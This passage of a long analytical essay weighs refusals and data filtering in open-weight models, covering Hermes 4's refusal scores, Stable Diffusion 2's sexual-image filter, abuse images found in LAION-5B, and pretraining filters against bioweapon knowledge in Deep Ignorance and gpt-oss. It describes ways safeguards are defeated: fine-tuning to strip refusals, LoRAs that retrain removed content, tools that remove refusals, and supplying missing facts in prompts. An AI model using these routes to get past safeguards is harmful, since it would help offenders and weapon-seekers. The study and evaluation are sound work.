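So if Hermes 4 does refuse to discuss methods of suicide, Nous may not have intended it. The refusal could come from the model Nous started with, or from the models that wrote the training examples. For some programming tasks, Nous used reasoning and answers from DeepSeek's R1. Hartford complained in 2023 that small models had picked up OpenAI's judgements by training on ChatGPT's replies. Hermes 4 could have picked up judgements in the same way, although programming tasks are unlikely to pass on many opinions.

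### How much a fine-tune maker can change

Nous made the smallest Hermes 4 from a 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model that the Chinese company Alibaba had released without training it to be an assistant. Alibaba also published its own assistant based on that model, so readers can compare what the two companies did with the same starting point.

With reasoning switched on, Alibaba's version scored 42.2 on RefusalBench and Nous's scored 74.3. The two models have the same origin and size, and the 32-point gap is mostly due to who did the final training. Users get a noticeably different model depending on which version they download.

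But a fine-tune maker doesn't have complete control. Nous used largely the same examples for all three sizes of Hermes 4 and made the two bigger ones from Meta's Llama 3.1. With reasoning, those two scored 59.5 and 57.1, well below the smallest model's 74.3, so the starting model or its size seems to matter. The smallest model's score fell to 39.9 when it answered without reasoning first, so a user can make it refuse far more often by changing one setting.

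Nous presents high RefusalBench scores as evidence that Hermes 4 conforms to the user's values. The scores don't fully support that claim, because the benchmark includes no users with values of their own. If a school wants a chatbot to decline sexual questions, a model that answers them doesn't conform to the school's values. To test conformity, Nous would have to give a model different users' wishes and check that it refuses or helps as each user wants.

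Another result in the technical report suggests that a model can refuse less and still be worse at following exact instructions. IFEval, a widely used test, measures whether models follow instructions that a program can check, such as rules about the length or format of an answer. Nous's version of the 14-billion-parameter model refused less than Alibaba's but scored lower on IFEval with reasoning, at 74.8 against 91.6.

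Nous has some evidence that Hermes 4 is easier to steer. It gave several models a standing instruction to stop flattering the user. Most became less polite on the surface while their reasoning stayed the same, but Hermes 4's written reasoning included an explicit aim of avoiding deference. In another trial, Nous changed the hidden label on the model's turn from "assistant" to "me", and Hermes 4 often began to speak as a peer with a personality of its own. Nous, which made the model, based these observations on a small number of conversations and gives no count of how often each behavior occurred. They make the claim plausible but don't cancel out the IFEval result.

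### Hermes 4.3

Nous later released Hermes 4.3, which has 36 billion parameters and is built on a model from the Chinese company ByteDance. Nous Research's *Hermes 4.3 36B* again describes it as "aligned to you". The model scored 74.60 on RefusalBench without reasoning and 72.29 with it, so reasoning no longer made it more willing to answer.

According to the description that genevaquant copied, this score beat a previous best of 59.5 for the middle-sized Hermes 4. But Nous had already reported 74.3 for the smallest one, and an improvement of 0.3 points over that is too small to mean much. By then, models with quite different origins were about equally permissive.

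In *Introducing Hermes 4.3*, Nous Research wrote that it prides itself on "giving the user the broadest agency in exploration". It also promised to publish every reply from the tests with its score. Few developers publish this much, and it lets outsiders check how Hermes behaves in the three exceptions without running the model.

Hermes 4.3 appears to be the latest model in the series, since Nous Research listed nothing newer among its research highlights in August 2026. By then it was prominently featuring Hermes Agent, a program that runs on a user's own server, remembers what it learns and carries out tasks.

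### Two other makers' choices

Nous wanted fewer refusals on almost every subject. Perplexity, an American AI search company, had a narrower aim when it released R1 1776 in February 2025. DeepSeek's R1 tended to avoid subjects that the Chinese government censors, or to repeat the government's position on them. Perplexity trained R1 further to answer questions on these subjects and published the new weights, naming the model after the year of American independence.

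Removing refusals would not have been enough for this, because when a model repeats an official line, somebody has to decide what it should say instead. Some questions have a correct answer to restore, such as whether soldiers killed protesters in Beijing in 1989. Taiwan's status is more difficult because people disagree about both what it is and what it ought to be. Anyone who trains a model to discuss it has to choose which answers to train on, and most users will never see the rejected ones.

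"Uncensored" can mean uncensored about one subject, as with R1 1776. R1 also declined many requests that had nothing to do with Chinese politics, and Perplexity had not set out to change those refusals. A later version of R1 scored only 16.7 on RefusalBench.

An independent developer made the image model Pony Diffusion by fine-tuning Stable Diffusion. People use it to draw cartoon, anime and animal characters, often in sexual scenes. The illustrator in the first section would probably find it much more useful than Stable Diffusion.

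The maker still set limits through the training data, keeping many sexual images but filtering out some explicit material as inappropriate. The maker also removed artists' names from the image descriptions so that users couldn't get a living artist's style just by typing a name. These choices affect what the model can do, so rewording a request won't get around them. A user who wants a particular artist's style has to find a LoRA for it or train one.

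Pony Diffusion's maker is permissive about what the model draws, but excluded some sexual images from the data and decided that artists had a claim to their names. The first decision resembles the usual exceptions. The second favours third parties over the user, and many users would have decided differently.

### Do users choose their values or adopt the maker's?

Anyone who downloads and uses one of these models adopts decisions that other people made. For the largest Hermes 4, these include Meta's choices about Llama and Nous's choices about what a good answer looks like. Some of Nous's choices were quite personal. For example, it chose between two methods for inventing training tasks in a given subject "via a vibe inspection".

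Users usually can't see these decisions in detail. They can choose a model by the general direction its makers advertise, such as fewer refusals or less Chinese censorship, much as readers choose a newspaper for its outlook without approving each article. But newspaper readers at least see the articles, while a Hermes user may not discover how the model handles a question about self-harm until somebody asks one.

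Supporters of open weights can reply that nobody has to keep a model they dislike. Adding standing instructions is free, and Nous tells users that these will change the model's policies as well as its style. Switching to another fine-tune takes one download. Removing refusals takes a tool such as Heretic and a computer that can run the whole model, which is very expensive for the largest Hermes 4. Users of a closed model can also switch to a competitor, but they can't keep a copy of the old model and alter it.

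This reply is strong for people who want fewer limits but weaker for people who want different ones, because taking a value out of a model has become much easier than putting one in. Training the largest Hermes 4 took 71,616 hours of computing on Nvidia's B200 chips, which would have taken about 16 days on the 192 chips Nous had. The smallest version took 4,454 hours, or about a day on the same machines. A church or a school could afford something much smaller, such as a LoRA trained on a few thousand examples, but it would still need someone who knows how to write the examples and check the result.

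Most people probably won't do either. Hermes-4-14B had about 196,000 downloads in a single month on its Hugging Face page, but no one else can see whether the owner of a private copy changed the defaults. If people leave these settings alone, as they tend to do on their phones, the maker's values will apply most of the time, even though every user is free to reject them.

Users' freedom to leave limits a maker's power. Nous can't stop anyone from undoing its decisions, and if it added refusals that users disliked, they could keep using the old version. In that sense, users have more control over Nous than ChatGPT's users have over OpenAI. But this control is mostly the ability to choose whom to trust and to change their minds later.

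The same freedom lets a determined user remove a fine-tune's refusals or download a model without them, so its maker's exceptions can't protect children or trafficking victims from that user.

Self-harm may be the exception best suited to a default, although it was the hardest of the three to reconcile with user control. A person in crisis is unlikely to retrain the model first to remove the default. A refusal, or better still a humane reply, could help them in that moment, and anyone who decides beforehand that they want a model without that limit can still have one.

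## Stable Diffusion 2: removing sexual images to prevent child abuse material

In November 2022, Stability AI added a limit to its image model Stable Diffusion 2.0 by filtering the training data instead of having the model refuse requests. It removed sexual images from the data so that the model would learn little about how to draw them.

Stability AI's *Stable Diffusion 2.0 Release* mentions the filtering in half a sentence, but users soon noticed. They called the missing material "NSFW" ("not safe for work"), which covers nudity as well as sex. According to The Decoder's *Stable Diffusion v2 removes NSFW images and causes protests*, the company's founder, Emad Mostaque, replied on the chat service Discord, "You can't have children and NSFW content in an open model", so a developer has to remove one or the other. He said he was protecting against child abuse and had no objection to sexual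 images as such.

He was worried that a model could make abuse images from lawful pictures of children and lawful pictures of adults, even if it had not been trained on any abuse images.

### Why deleting abuse images is not enough

A developer trains an image model on captioned pictures. The training program adds random noise to a picture, gives the model the noisy version with its caption, and adjusts the weights so that the model gets better at identifying the added noise. To make a new picture, the model starts from pure noise and removes it step by step, guided by the user's words.

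An image model uses the same weights for every caption, so it can apply what it learns from one group of pictures when it draws something else. A model trained on many pictures of otters and bishops can draw an otter dressed as a bishop, though nobody ever photographed one. This ability has limits, and Hugging Face's *Stable Diffusion v2-1-base Model Card* says that version 2.1 struggles to draw a red cube on top of a blue sphere. But most of what people like about image models depends on combining things that never appeared together in the training pictures.

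A model trained on both family photographs and adult pornography can combine the two, so it might still be able to produce child abuse images even if the developer deleted every such image from the training data. To prevent this through the data alone, the developer has to remove either the family photographs or the pornography, although both are lawful.

A company would understandably choose to remove sexual images rather than images of children. A general model that couldn't draw children would be useless for picture books and family portraits. Images of children would also be harder to filter out, since the filter would have to judge whether thousands of faces were 17 or 19.

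A reader who commented on The Algorithmic Bridge's *Stable Diffusion 2 Is Not What Users Expected* pointed out that Midjourney, an image service that keeps its weights private, can train on sexual pictures and then block sexual requests. Stability AI can't block requests to a model on someone else's computer, which is presumably why Mostaque wrote "in an open model".

### What users objected to

Some users thought Stability AI should not be the one to decide. Creative Bloq quoted one who wanted the decision "in the hands of the end user" and another who accused the company of forcing "puritan values onto everyone". A moderator of Unstable Diffusion, a community that wanted image models without such restrictions, compared the model to an artist's brush, which people are free to use to draw anything.

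The brush comparison is similar to Hartford's comparisons with a knife and a toaster, but the argument from ownership is weaker for these users than it was for him. Stability AI left sexual images out of the training data for a model it was giving away, and it didn't interfere with anyone's computer. That doesn't violate users' rights, just as a publisher doesn't violate its readers' rights by not printing erotica.

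The users' better argument was that they had few alternatives. The Algorithmic Bridge described Stable Diffusion as the only high-quality open-source image model at the time. When one company makes the model that almost everybody builds on, what it leaves out affects people who never agreed to the omissions, even if the company owes them nothing.

Others complained about accuracy. One user in Creative Bloq's article said the filter had flagged "every other classical painting" when they last checked. Another predicted that the model would be worse at everything because it couldn't draw what was missing from its training images.

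Users were also angry that version 2.0 stopped imitating many living artists by name, and they assumed that Stability AI had removed the artists' work. Mostaque denied this. He said that the company had replaced the text encoder, which turns a user's words into numbers the image model can use, and that the previous encoder, from OpenAI, recognized many more artists and celebrities. Meyer (2022), in *Stable Diffusion’s push to develop A.I. ‘art’ technology is like a sprint*, still thought it reasonable to suspect legal motives for the changes.

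Mostaque told critics of the sexual filter that they could train the missing content back in. He called the model a pizza base to which people could add their own toppings, and said that adding content to a trained model is much easier than removing it. *A Top A.I. Art Generator's Latest Version Prohibits Mimicking Work* (Whiddington, 2022) quotes one satisfied Reddit user, who expected Stability AI to have fewer legal problems while "we add back what we want".

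This reply creates a problem for Mostaque's original argument. If someone trains a model that can still draw children on adult sexual images, the result is an open model with both, which he said nobody should have. The filter can still keep Stability AI from supplying the combination itself, and keep people from getting it without some effort or a fine-tune maker's help.

That effort could be considerable in 2022. The reader who compared Stability AI with Midjourney thought only companies could afford the training. LoRAs have since made such training much cheaper.

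### How strict to make the filter

Stability AI used a classifier made by LAION, the non-profit that compiled the training data. This program gives each picture a score from 0 to 1 for how likely it is to be unsafe. The developer picks a threshold and removes every picture that scores above it, so a lower threshold means a stricter filter.

Suppose a developer has 100,000 pictures, of which 3,000 are sexual. The figures below are invented, but they show the choice the developer faces.

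| Threshold | Sexual pictures removed | Sexual pictures missed | Other pictures removed by mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.98 (loose) | 1,800 | 1,200 | 100 |
| 0.1 (strict) | 2,970 | 30 | 5,000 |

Moving from the loose threshold to the strict one removes another 1,170 sexual pictures and another 4,900 ordinary ones. A nudity classifier is more likely to wrongly flag pictures of swimmers and wrestlers than pictures of kitchens. If 20,000 of the ordinary pictures show people and nearly all the mistakes are among them, the developer loses about a quarter of its pictures of people.

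For Stable Diffusion 2.0, Stability AI set the filter's threshold at 0.1, so the filter removed a picture even if the classifier rated it almost 90% likely to be harmless. Stability AI acknowledged in *Stable Diffusion v2.1 and DreamStudio Updates 7-Dec 22* (2022) that the filter "dramatically cut down" the number of people in the data. The model had become better at buildings and landscapes, but users had to work harder to get good pictures even of fully dressed people.

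For version 2.1, released that December, the company raised the threshold to 0.98 and said it had listened to its users. It continued training version 2.0 instead of starting again. The base model had completed 1.4 million training steps under the strict filter, and the company added another 220,000, about 14% of the total, under the looser one. Stability AI said the new filter still removed adult content but made fewer mistakes, and that the model now produced better anatomy and hands.

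A threshold of 0.98 allows a picture rated 97% likely to be unsafe to stay in the dataset, but it may have let in less pornography than that suggests. If the classifier gives nearly all explicit pictures a score above 0.98, the higher threshold mostly brings back doubtful cases. The strict filter was also imperfect. In *Stable Diffusion v2*, a discussion on the forum of the teaching group fast.ai, one user called it "trivial" to get NSFW pictures from version 2.0.

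Users had no formal say in these decisions, but within weeks their complaints had led the developer to move the threshold almost from one end of the scale to the other. Users of private copies can't themselves change what a developer has left out of the data, but they can evidently get the developer to change it if many of them complain, at least when the developer wants them to adopt its next model.

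In the numerical example, every removal of a sexual picture also counts as a success, which obscures the loss of lawful pictures. Stability AI's stated aim was to prevent child abuse material, but nearly all of the 3,000 sexual pictures would be lawful pictures of adults, so even a perfect classifier of sexual content would remove almost only lawful material. Only Mostaque's argument about combination justifies that loss.

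### The older model

Neither filter affected Stable Diffusion 1.5, which Runway ML, a New York company, had published in October 2022, a month before version 2.0. Runway had built on work at a Munich university and used computing power that Stability AI provided. Version 1.5's training data included explicit pictures of adults as well as ordinary pictures of children. People who disliked version 2.0 could keep using version 1.5.

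Many people kept using version 1.5, including people who wanted to make abuse images. Thorn, a non-profit that builds technology against child sexual abuse, has studied online communities dedicated to such abuse. Its *Mitigating the risk of generative AI models creating Child Sexual Abuse Materials* (2024) reports that version 1.5 was still the most used base model among offenders in these communities almost two years after Stability AI had released a filtered successor. They usually worked with versions fine-tuned on adult sexual images, and some added LoRAs trained on abuse images.

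Runway removed version 1.5 from Hugging Face on 29 August 2024. ABC News' *Child abuse images removed from AI image-generator training source, researchers say* reports that days earlier David Evan Harris, a researcher in Berkeley, had asked the company why the model was still publicly available. Runway called the removal a planned retirement of old research models. By then people had been downloading version 1.5 and building on it for almost two years, and removing the original didn't affect their copies.

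### Abuse images in LAION-5B

The debate in 2022 was about the child abuse material a model could generate after training on lawful pictures. In 2023 David Thiel, chief technologist at the Stanford Internet Observatory, found that the training data had also included images of child sexual abuse.

LAION-5B is a list of more than five billion links to pictures on the web, with their captions. LAION compiled it automatically from a broad crawl of the internet, and developers used parts of it to train the Stable Diffusion models. LAION does not distribute the pictures, so anyone who wants to train on them must download them from the original sites.

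Thiel (2023), in *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models*, had to search this list without viewing the abuse images, because American law doesn't let researchers go looking for them. He told Hendrix (2023), in *Exposing the Rotten Reality of AI Training Data*, that he began with the pictures LAION's own classifier had scored as most likely to be unsafe. He sent their web addresses to PhotoDNA, a Microsoft service that makes a fingerprint of a picture and compares it with fingerprints of known abuse images. The Canadian Centre for Child Protection, which may lawfully view such material, then checked the matches.

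Thiel used the confirmed matches to find more. The dataset includes a numerical description of each picture, and pictures with similar subjects have similar numbers, so he could search for the pictures closest to each match. In one segment of the data, PhotoDNA found 27 matches, and a search for similar pictures returned 2,773 results, according to MediaPost's *AI Data Trained On Models Containing Child Sexual Abuse*. Across the whole dataset, these searches gave him hundreds of thousands of new candidates to check with PhotoDNA. He also ran a Thorn classifier that can flag uncatalogued abuse images, and compared the data with a list of exact fingerprints from the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children in the United States.

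404 Media's *Largest Dataset Powering AI Images Removed After Discovery of Child Sexual Abuse* reported that Thiel found 3,226 suspected abuse images and that outside organisations confirmed 1,008 of them. The true number was probably higher, because about 30% of the links he checked were already dead and he expected abuse images to disappear from the web faster than most pictures. His "gut feeling" was that the total might be two to five times what he had found.

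Even so, only a few thousand of the more than five billion pictures were abuse images, so they may not have changed what the models could do. Thiel thought they probably had some influence, particularly where the data contained many copies of the same picture, since repetition could teach a model to reproduce a specific victim. But he didn't claim that they added much to the models' ability to combine children with sexual activity. His study therefore supports Mostaque on the central point. If LAION had removed every abuse image before anyone trained a model on the data, version 1.5 would probably still have been able to make new ones.

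LAION had tried to keep such images out with its own classifier and a list of keywords, but Thiel said some of the keywords made little sense. Nobody who posts abuse images labels them "underaged", for example. He thought LAION could have caught every known image if it had worked with a child protection organisation while building the dataset.

The case also offers an argument for openness, since Thiel could do the study only because LAION had published its data. He suspected that closed models had the same problem to varying degrees, and he wanted their developers to let outsiders audit the training data. He also said newer versions of Stable Diffusion had improved in some ways, but that their makers had disclosed less about the training. A limit in training data is hard to verify unless outsiders can inspect the data, and most open-weight developers don't publish theirs.

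### Cleaning the dataset

LAION withdrew the dataset in December 2023. Thiel explained to Hendrix that deleting the bad links wasn't simple because many people had copies of the old list. Anyone could have compared an old copy with a corrected one to see which links had been removed, then used those links to find abuse images.

LAION (2024) solved this by deleting tens of millions of other links along with the suspected ones, so that nobody could pick those out by comparing the versions. To find the suspected links, it compared the fingerprints of its pictures with a list from Thiel and about 16.2 million fingerprints from the Canadian centre and the Internet Watch Foundation, a British organisation that finds abuse images online and works to have them taken down. It found 2,236, including Thiel's 1,008.

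LAION published the result, Re-LAION-5B, in two versions in August 2024. For the less filtered version, it removed pictures that both scored above 0.95 on its classifier and had suspicious words in their captions. This removed about 65 million pictures, or 1.1% of the original dataset, which is roughly 29,000 for each suspected link. For the stricter version, it removed every picture that scored above 0.45, about 176 million or 3%, to exclude most sexual content. LAION wants developers who trained on the old dataset to use one of the new ones.

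LAION chose 0.95 because nearly all the matches scored above 0.99 and, it says, none scored below 0.95, but its own record of the work lists 92 samples from Thiel with lower scores. The strict filter in Stable Diffusion 2.0 would have caught nearly all the known abuse images, a year before anyone had counted them. The looser filter in 2.1 would have let those 92 through if they were in the part of the dataset that Stability AI used. Filtering by score, at any threshold, can't replace checking pictures against lists of known abuse images.

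LAION and Thiel still disagree about the scale. LAION calls 2,236 an upper bound and says it refutes claims of many thousands. But the figure covers only images that the child protection organisations had already catalogued, and LAION looked for exact copies. Thiel told Hendrix that any change to a picture breaks an exact match. LAION is more convincing when it says that many of its 2,236 links are probably dead, because organisations that find such images try to have them taken down.

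The new dataset helps people train future models but doesn't change existing ones, where Thiel said most of the harm was. After LAION published the dataset, he praised the work and called for the withdrawal of the "tainted models". He had already told Fortune (2023) that legitimate platforms could stop offering the old version of Stable Diffusion for download.

### What companies promised in 2024

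In April 2024 ten companies signed Safety by Design, a set of commitments organised by the non-profits Thorn and All Tech Is Human. Thorn wanted to make models less able to produce abuse images, make the images people still produce easier to detect, and slow the spread of the tools offenders use. It addresses model-hosting hubs as well as developers, because an offender who can't get what he wants from a base model will look for a fine-tuned version.

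The signatories included several companies that publish open weights, among them Meta, Mistral AI and Stability AI. Civitai, a model hub, also signed, and Invoke, which makes software for working with image models, joined in July. Hugging Face helped write the paper that set out the principles, but it was not among the signatories that Thorn (2025) listed the following March. The list also did not include Runway, which had published version 1.5, or Alibaba and DeepSeek, two of the largest Chinese developers of open models.

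The signatories promised to report on their progress. Thorn recommended reporting every three months, but a progress report by its researcher Portnoff shows that only Civitai, Invoke and the synthetic media company Metaphysic agreed to that. The large developers chose to report once a year. The commitments are voluntary, and Thorn relied at first on what companies said about themselves, though it hopes that work with standards bodies will lead to outside audits.

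Some developers, though not all, have kept filtering since then. FLUX.1 Kontext's developers, for example, aimed to remove only abuse images and nonconsensual intimate images. Users can't infer from this narrow aim how much lawful material was removed, since Stability AI's aim in 2022 was also narrow. Stability AI banned sexual content in 2025, so anyone who now follows Mostaque's old advice and trains the missing content into a model covered by that policy will break the company's rules by using that model.

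### Has filtering reduced abuse?

Thorn found that in June 2023 photorealistic AI-generated images made up less than 1% of the abuse files it sampled from the communities it studies. In an update the following year, they still made up about 1%. Over the same period, the share of AI-generated images that looked photorealistic rose from 66% to 82.8%. The Internet Watch Foundation reported similar findings on realism in July 2024.

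These communities share so many files that one percent is still a large number, and even a small share can do disproportionate damage. Investigators who can't tell a generated child from a real one may spend time looking for a victim who doesn't exist, which delays help for real victims. Some offenders train models on pictures of past victims to make more pictures of the same children. Thorn's sample also leaves out much of what happens in schools, where pupils have used "nudifying" apps on photographs of their classmates.

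The figures are weak evidence about the effect of Stability AI's filter, however, because offenders could get version 1.5 throughout. The association in the first section between filtering and less sexual use of Stable Diffusion is more relevant, but much sexual use is lawful. Less of it in one model also doesn't mean less abuse overall if people have gone back to an older model.

Offenders mostly chose version 1.5 even though versions 2.0 and 2.1 were also free to download, which suggests that filtering made the later models less useful to them. But many people with lawful purposes also stayed with version 1.5, and thousands of fine-tunes built on it were available, so offenders may have preferred it just because it had the best tools.

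LoRAs further weaken the case for filtering, since people can use them to train a concept back in even if the filter was perfect. An offender who already has abuse images has all the training material he needs. Others can use models that someone else has lawfully trained further. The models that offenders favoured had usually been trained this way on adult sexual images, by people who may have wanted only adult pictures.

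The same technique makes the filter less of a burden on lawful users. The illustrator in the first section can use a LoRA to restore what Stability AI removed, if somebody has made one and a hub will host it. A determined offender can get around the filter in much the same way, so it is most likely to stop people who would type a request but wouldn't look for another model. Stopping them is worthwhile, but the people who run nudifying apps choose the model for their customers and have every reason to pick an unfiltered one.

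Filtering would probably have achieved more if it had started with the first widely used models. Anyone who wanted sexual images would then have had to pay 2022 prices to train a model to produce them, with no free unfiltered version to go back to. That might have delayed them by only a year or two, but the filter in version 2.0 didn't cause even that delay, because people already had the unfiltered earlier version on their computers.

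Mostaque's argument also allowed for a model trained without pictures of children, which would suit the illustrator better. Her comic has no children in it, so she could use a model that had learned to draw adult bodies but not children. Thiel mentioned removing pictures of children as one way to rebuild a dataset. Such a model would be no more tamper-resistant than version 2.0, and perhaps less so, since ordinary pictures of children are easy to find and train on. But the burden would fall on people who need both kinds of picture, instead of on every adult who wants lawful sexual ones. A fine-tune maker can't easily offer such a model, because removing something a base model has already learned is much harder than adding something new. The illustrator would have to wait for a developer willing to train one from the start.

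## Deep Ignorance and gpt-oss: leaving biological weapons knowledge out of training

Stability AI's filter was easy to get around partly because an image model can combine what it learned from different lawful pictures. Biological weapons may be easier to keep out of a language model's knowledge, because knowing about them requires many precise facts that ordinary text doesn't contain. EleutherAI, a non-profit that publishes open models, tested this with the UK government's AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford.

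In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several language models from scratch, removing text about dangerous biology from the training data of some. They then tried to teach those models the missing information. EleutherAI's blog post about the work, also titled *Deep Ignorance*, explains that developers of open models had mostly borrowed safeguards designed for closed ones, such as refusals. Users can remove these by fine-tuning, sometimes unintentionally. A model trained without information on how to make a bomb is unlikely to help someone make one, even if it never refuses a question.

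### How the filter worked

A language model acquires most of its knowledge during pretraining, the first and longest stage of training. The training program adjusts the model's weights to improve its predictions of the next token (a word or part of a word) in an enormous amount of text. After pretraining, when the knowledge is already in the weights, developers usually train the model to refuse harmful requests.

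The researchers started with 24,453 scientific papers that experts had labelled as relevant to biological threats, and used Meta's model Llama 3.3 to pick out about 6,000 key terms. A simple program then searched more than 400 million documents for these terms and kept every document that contained fewer than two of them.

Filtering by keywords alone makes many mistakes, since a leaflet about covering your cough may share words with a paper on dangerous pathogens. The second stage is therefore a classifier, a small language model that the researchers trained on about 198,000 labelled documents. Like Stability AI's classifier, it scores each flagged document, and the program removes those above a threshold. Most documents never reach the classifier, so it added less than 1% to the computing needed for training.

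The team tried two versions of the filter. The "strong" one skipped the classifier and removed everything the keyword list flagged, which was 8.42% of the pretraining documents, or more than 30 million. The "weak" one did the same for most of the data but added the classifier for the last part of training, when the model gets more specialised and higher-quality text. In that part, the keyword list alone removed 9.36% of the documents, while the list and the classifier together removed 4.96%, so the classifier kept nearly half of the documents the list flagged.

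The keyword list without the classifier removed around 8–9% of the data, and much of that was probably ordinary science. The University of Oxford's *Study finds filtered data stops openly-available AI models from performing dangerous tasks* wrongly attributes this figure to the keyword list and classifier together, and says they removed "only the relevant materials".

The team trained every 6.9-billion-parameter model on 550 billion tokens and changed only the data, so it could attribute differences between the models to the filter. Few researchers outside large companies can afford an experiment like this. The models were still small compared with gpt-oss-120b, which has about 17 times as many parameters. They also weren't trained as assistants, so the team could test their knowledge but not how helpful they would be over a long conversation.

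### What the proxy test can and can't show

To measure dangerous knowledge without publishing any, the team used WMDP-Bio (Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy), a multiple-choice test written by experts. The questions cover biology that is harmless in itself but that someone would probably need to know before working on a biological weapon. Each question has four options, so a model that knows nothing should get about 25% right by guessing.

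A model can do much better than that without knowing any biology. O'Brien and colleagues found that always choosing the longest answer scores 46%. They therefore made two stricter versions of the test. For the first, they dropped every question that three other models could answer from the options alone, which left 868 questions. For the second, which has 1,076 questions, they never showed a model the list of options and instead compared the probabilities the model assigned to each answer.

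A high score on either version wouldn't show that a model can help someone make a weapon. The test covers only facts, while making a weapon also takes laboratory skill, materials and good judgement when experiments go wrong. A low score is more informative, because a model that lacks the background knowledge is unlikely to manage the harder parts by itself.

But a low score is reassuring only about the kind of knowledge the test covers. The researchers took their filter's keywords from the same collection of papers as the test questions, so the filter suited this test particularly well. It might miss dangerous material written in different terms or another language.

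### What the filter prevented

The filtered models did about as well as guessing on the version without visible options, and scored below the unfiltered model on the multiple-choice version. The paper reports no loss of unrelated ability on tests of general knowledge, common sense and reading comprehension, though EleutherAI says the strong filter slightly lowered scores on the general knowledge test.

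The finding covers only unrelated abilities. O'Brien and colleagues left virology and medical genetics out of their measures of general ability because those subjects overlap too much with the proxy test. That makes sense for checking accidental damage, but it means the finding doesn't show how much worse the model has become at virology, and virologists are the lawful users most likely to lose something.

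The team then tried to undo the filter's effect by fine-tuning the models for 10,000 training steps on about 300 million tokens of the papers that the test questions came from. The filtered models' scores rose but stayed below the unfiltered model's.

"Deep Ignorance" compared filtering with circuit breaking, a technique used after pretraining that trains a model to scramble its internal processing when a forbidden subject comes up. Before any tampering, circuit breaking worked about as well as filtering, but a little fine-tuning on the biology papers undid it. Even fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text undid it, while the filtered models learned no dangerous biology that way. Someone who adapts a filtered model for legal drafting therefore won't remove the safeguard by accident.

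In the university's announcement, Stephen Casper said the filtered model had "no basis for acquiring dangerous capabilities, even after further training attempts". This is too strong, since further training did raise the scores. EleutherAI more carefully claims tamper resistance, not "tamper-robustness", and doesn't expect filtering to withstand training on unlimited good data.

The attack also took little computing power. It ran for about 17 hours on two Nvidia H200 chips, less than a hundredth of the chip-hours Nous needed to train its smallest Hermes 4. In a later version of *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2026) concede that 10,000 steps is not very many, and that anyone who can run a hundred can almost certainly run more. They think an attacker would have more trouble finding suitable text. Making the WMDP questions and datasets cost over $200,000, and a collection of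 truly dangerous documents might be harder to assemble. But they don't know how much text an attacker would need, or of what quality.

### Supplying the missing knowledge

A model doesn't have to remember a fact that is in its prompt. Deep Ignorance tested this with 1,000 questions that Claude wrote from the abstracts of biology papers. Each model answered the questions twice, once without the relevant abstract and once with it. The filtered models did little better than guessing without the abstract, but came close to the unfiltered model when they had it.

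Adding circuit breaking helped with this problem because it interferes with how a model uses information about a subject, as well as what it remembers. But an attacker can remove circuit breaking by fine-tuning the model, then give it the abstract.

| What the attacker does | Filtering alone | Filtering and circuit breaking |
|---|---|---|
| Asks questions directly | Scores are low | Scores are low |
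| Fine-tunes on 300 million tokens of papers | Scores rise but stay below the unfiltered model's | About the same, perhaps slightly better |
| Puts the relevant abstract in the prompt | Comes close to the unfiltered model | The model mostly fails to use it |
| Fine-tunes and supplies the abstract | Defence fails | Defence fails |

In a footnote to the 2025 version, O'Brien and colleagues argued that this weakness may not matter much, because an attacker who can find a document for the model can also read it, so the model adds little. This argument is fairly convincing when the attacker needs one fact from one abstract, but less so when a project needs hundreds of papers, because much of the work is deciding which papers matter and how they fit together.

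The team also tried teaching models false biology, hoping that wrong beliefs would be harder to correct than gaps would be to fill. They had Claude rewrite the papers with errors and mixed the results into the training data. This did no better than filtering alone and often raised the filtered models' scores, perhaps because the false papers still taught them what writing on the subject sounds like. The failure is lucky for anyone who cares about user control, because a model trained to misinform its user is much harder to defend than one that lacks the knowledge.

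### What OpenAI removed from gpt-oss

OpenAI released its gpt-oss models in August 2025, the same month that *Deep Ignorance* appeared. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) states that it filtered harmful content out of the pretraining data, "especially around hazardous biosecurity knowledge", by reusing filters built for GPT-4o. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) adds that OpenAI cut several biology datasets roughly in half.

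Outsiders can't check OpenAI's filter the way they can check EleutherAI's, because OpenAI published neither the data nor a precise account of what it removed. Stella Biderman, who co-wrote *Deep Ignorance*, told Fortune (2025) that companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic could easily afford this kind of research but "are incredibly secretive" about pretraining. She attributed the secrecy to competition and worries about copyright.

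OpenAI measured the effect of halving gpt-oss's biology data by comparing it with o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability whose biology data had not been halved. After Wallace and colleagues trained both models to stop refusing, the two did about equally well on biology, so halving the data had no clear effect.

This is compatible with EleutherAI's result. A model trained on half of a large body of material on a subject may learn almost as much as one trained on all of it, whereas EleutherAI tried to remove all the material on the subject. The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of the filters that OpenAI borrowed from GPT-4o, which may have been larger than the effect of the halving.

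Wallace and colleagues then attacked the model themselves, using a method they call malicious fine-tuning. They assumed an adversary who had machine-learning expertise, relevant data and a computing budget of at least a million dollars, but who could not train such a model from scratch. They first rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests until it refused almost none, which had little effect on its other abilities. They then trained it on biology problems and web browsing.

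The attack made the model better at several biology tests, but it was still worse than human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures. It scored one point higher than OpenAI's closed model o3 on one of the company's own tests and lower on the rest. On a set of tests from SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, the two models scored about the same on average.

OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below the level it calls "High", at which a model could meaningfully help novices create known biological threats. Its internal safety group concluded that the attacked version of gpt-oss-120b was also below that level, and the company released the weights. Outside reviewers had made 22 recommendations about the tests, and OpenAI reports acting on 11 of them, including nine of the 12 the reviewers considered most urgent.

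These tests are better evidence about gpt-oss than a count of refusals would be, because they measure what the model can do once its refusals are removed. They are weaker evidence about filtering. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't train the model on the documents the filter had removed, which might have made it more capable. EleutherAI's attacker did train on the missing knowledge, but with a tiny budget compared with OpenAI's. The web browser also let gpt-oss look up facts that its training data lacked, so a good score might reveal little about what the filter had removed.

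### Anthropic's experiment

Two weeks after the release of gpt-oss, *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (2025) reported an experiment at Anthropic. Chen, Tucker and colleagues used a classifier to remove text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, then trained pairs of models from scratch, one on the filtered data and one on the unfiltered.

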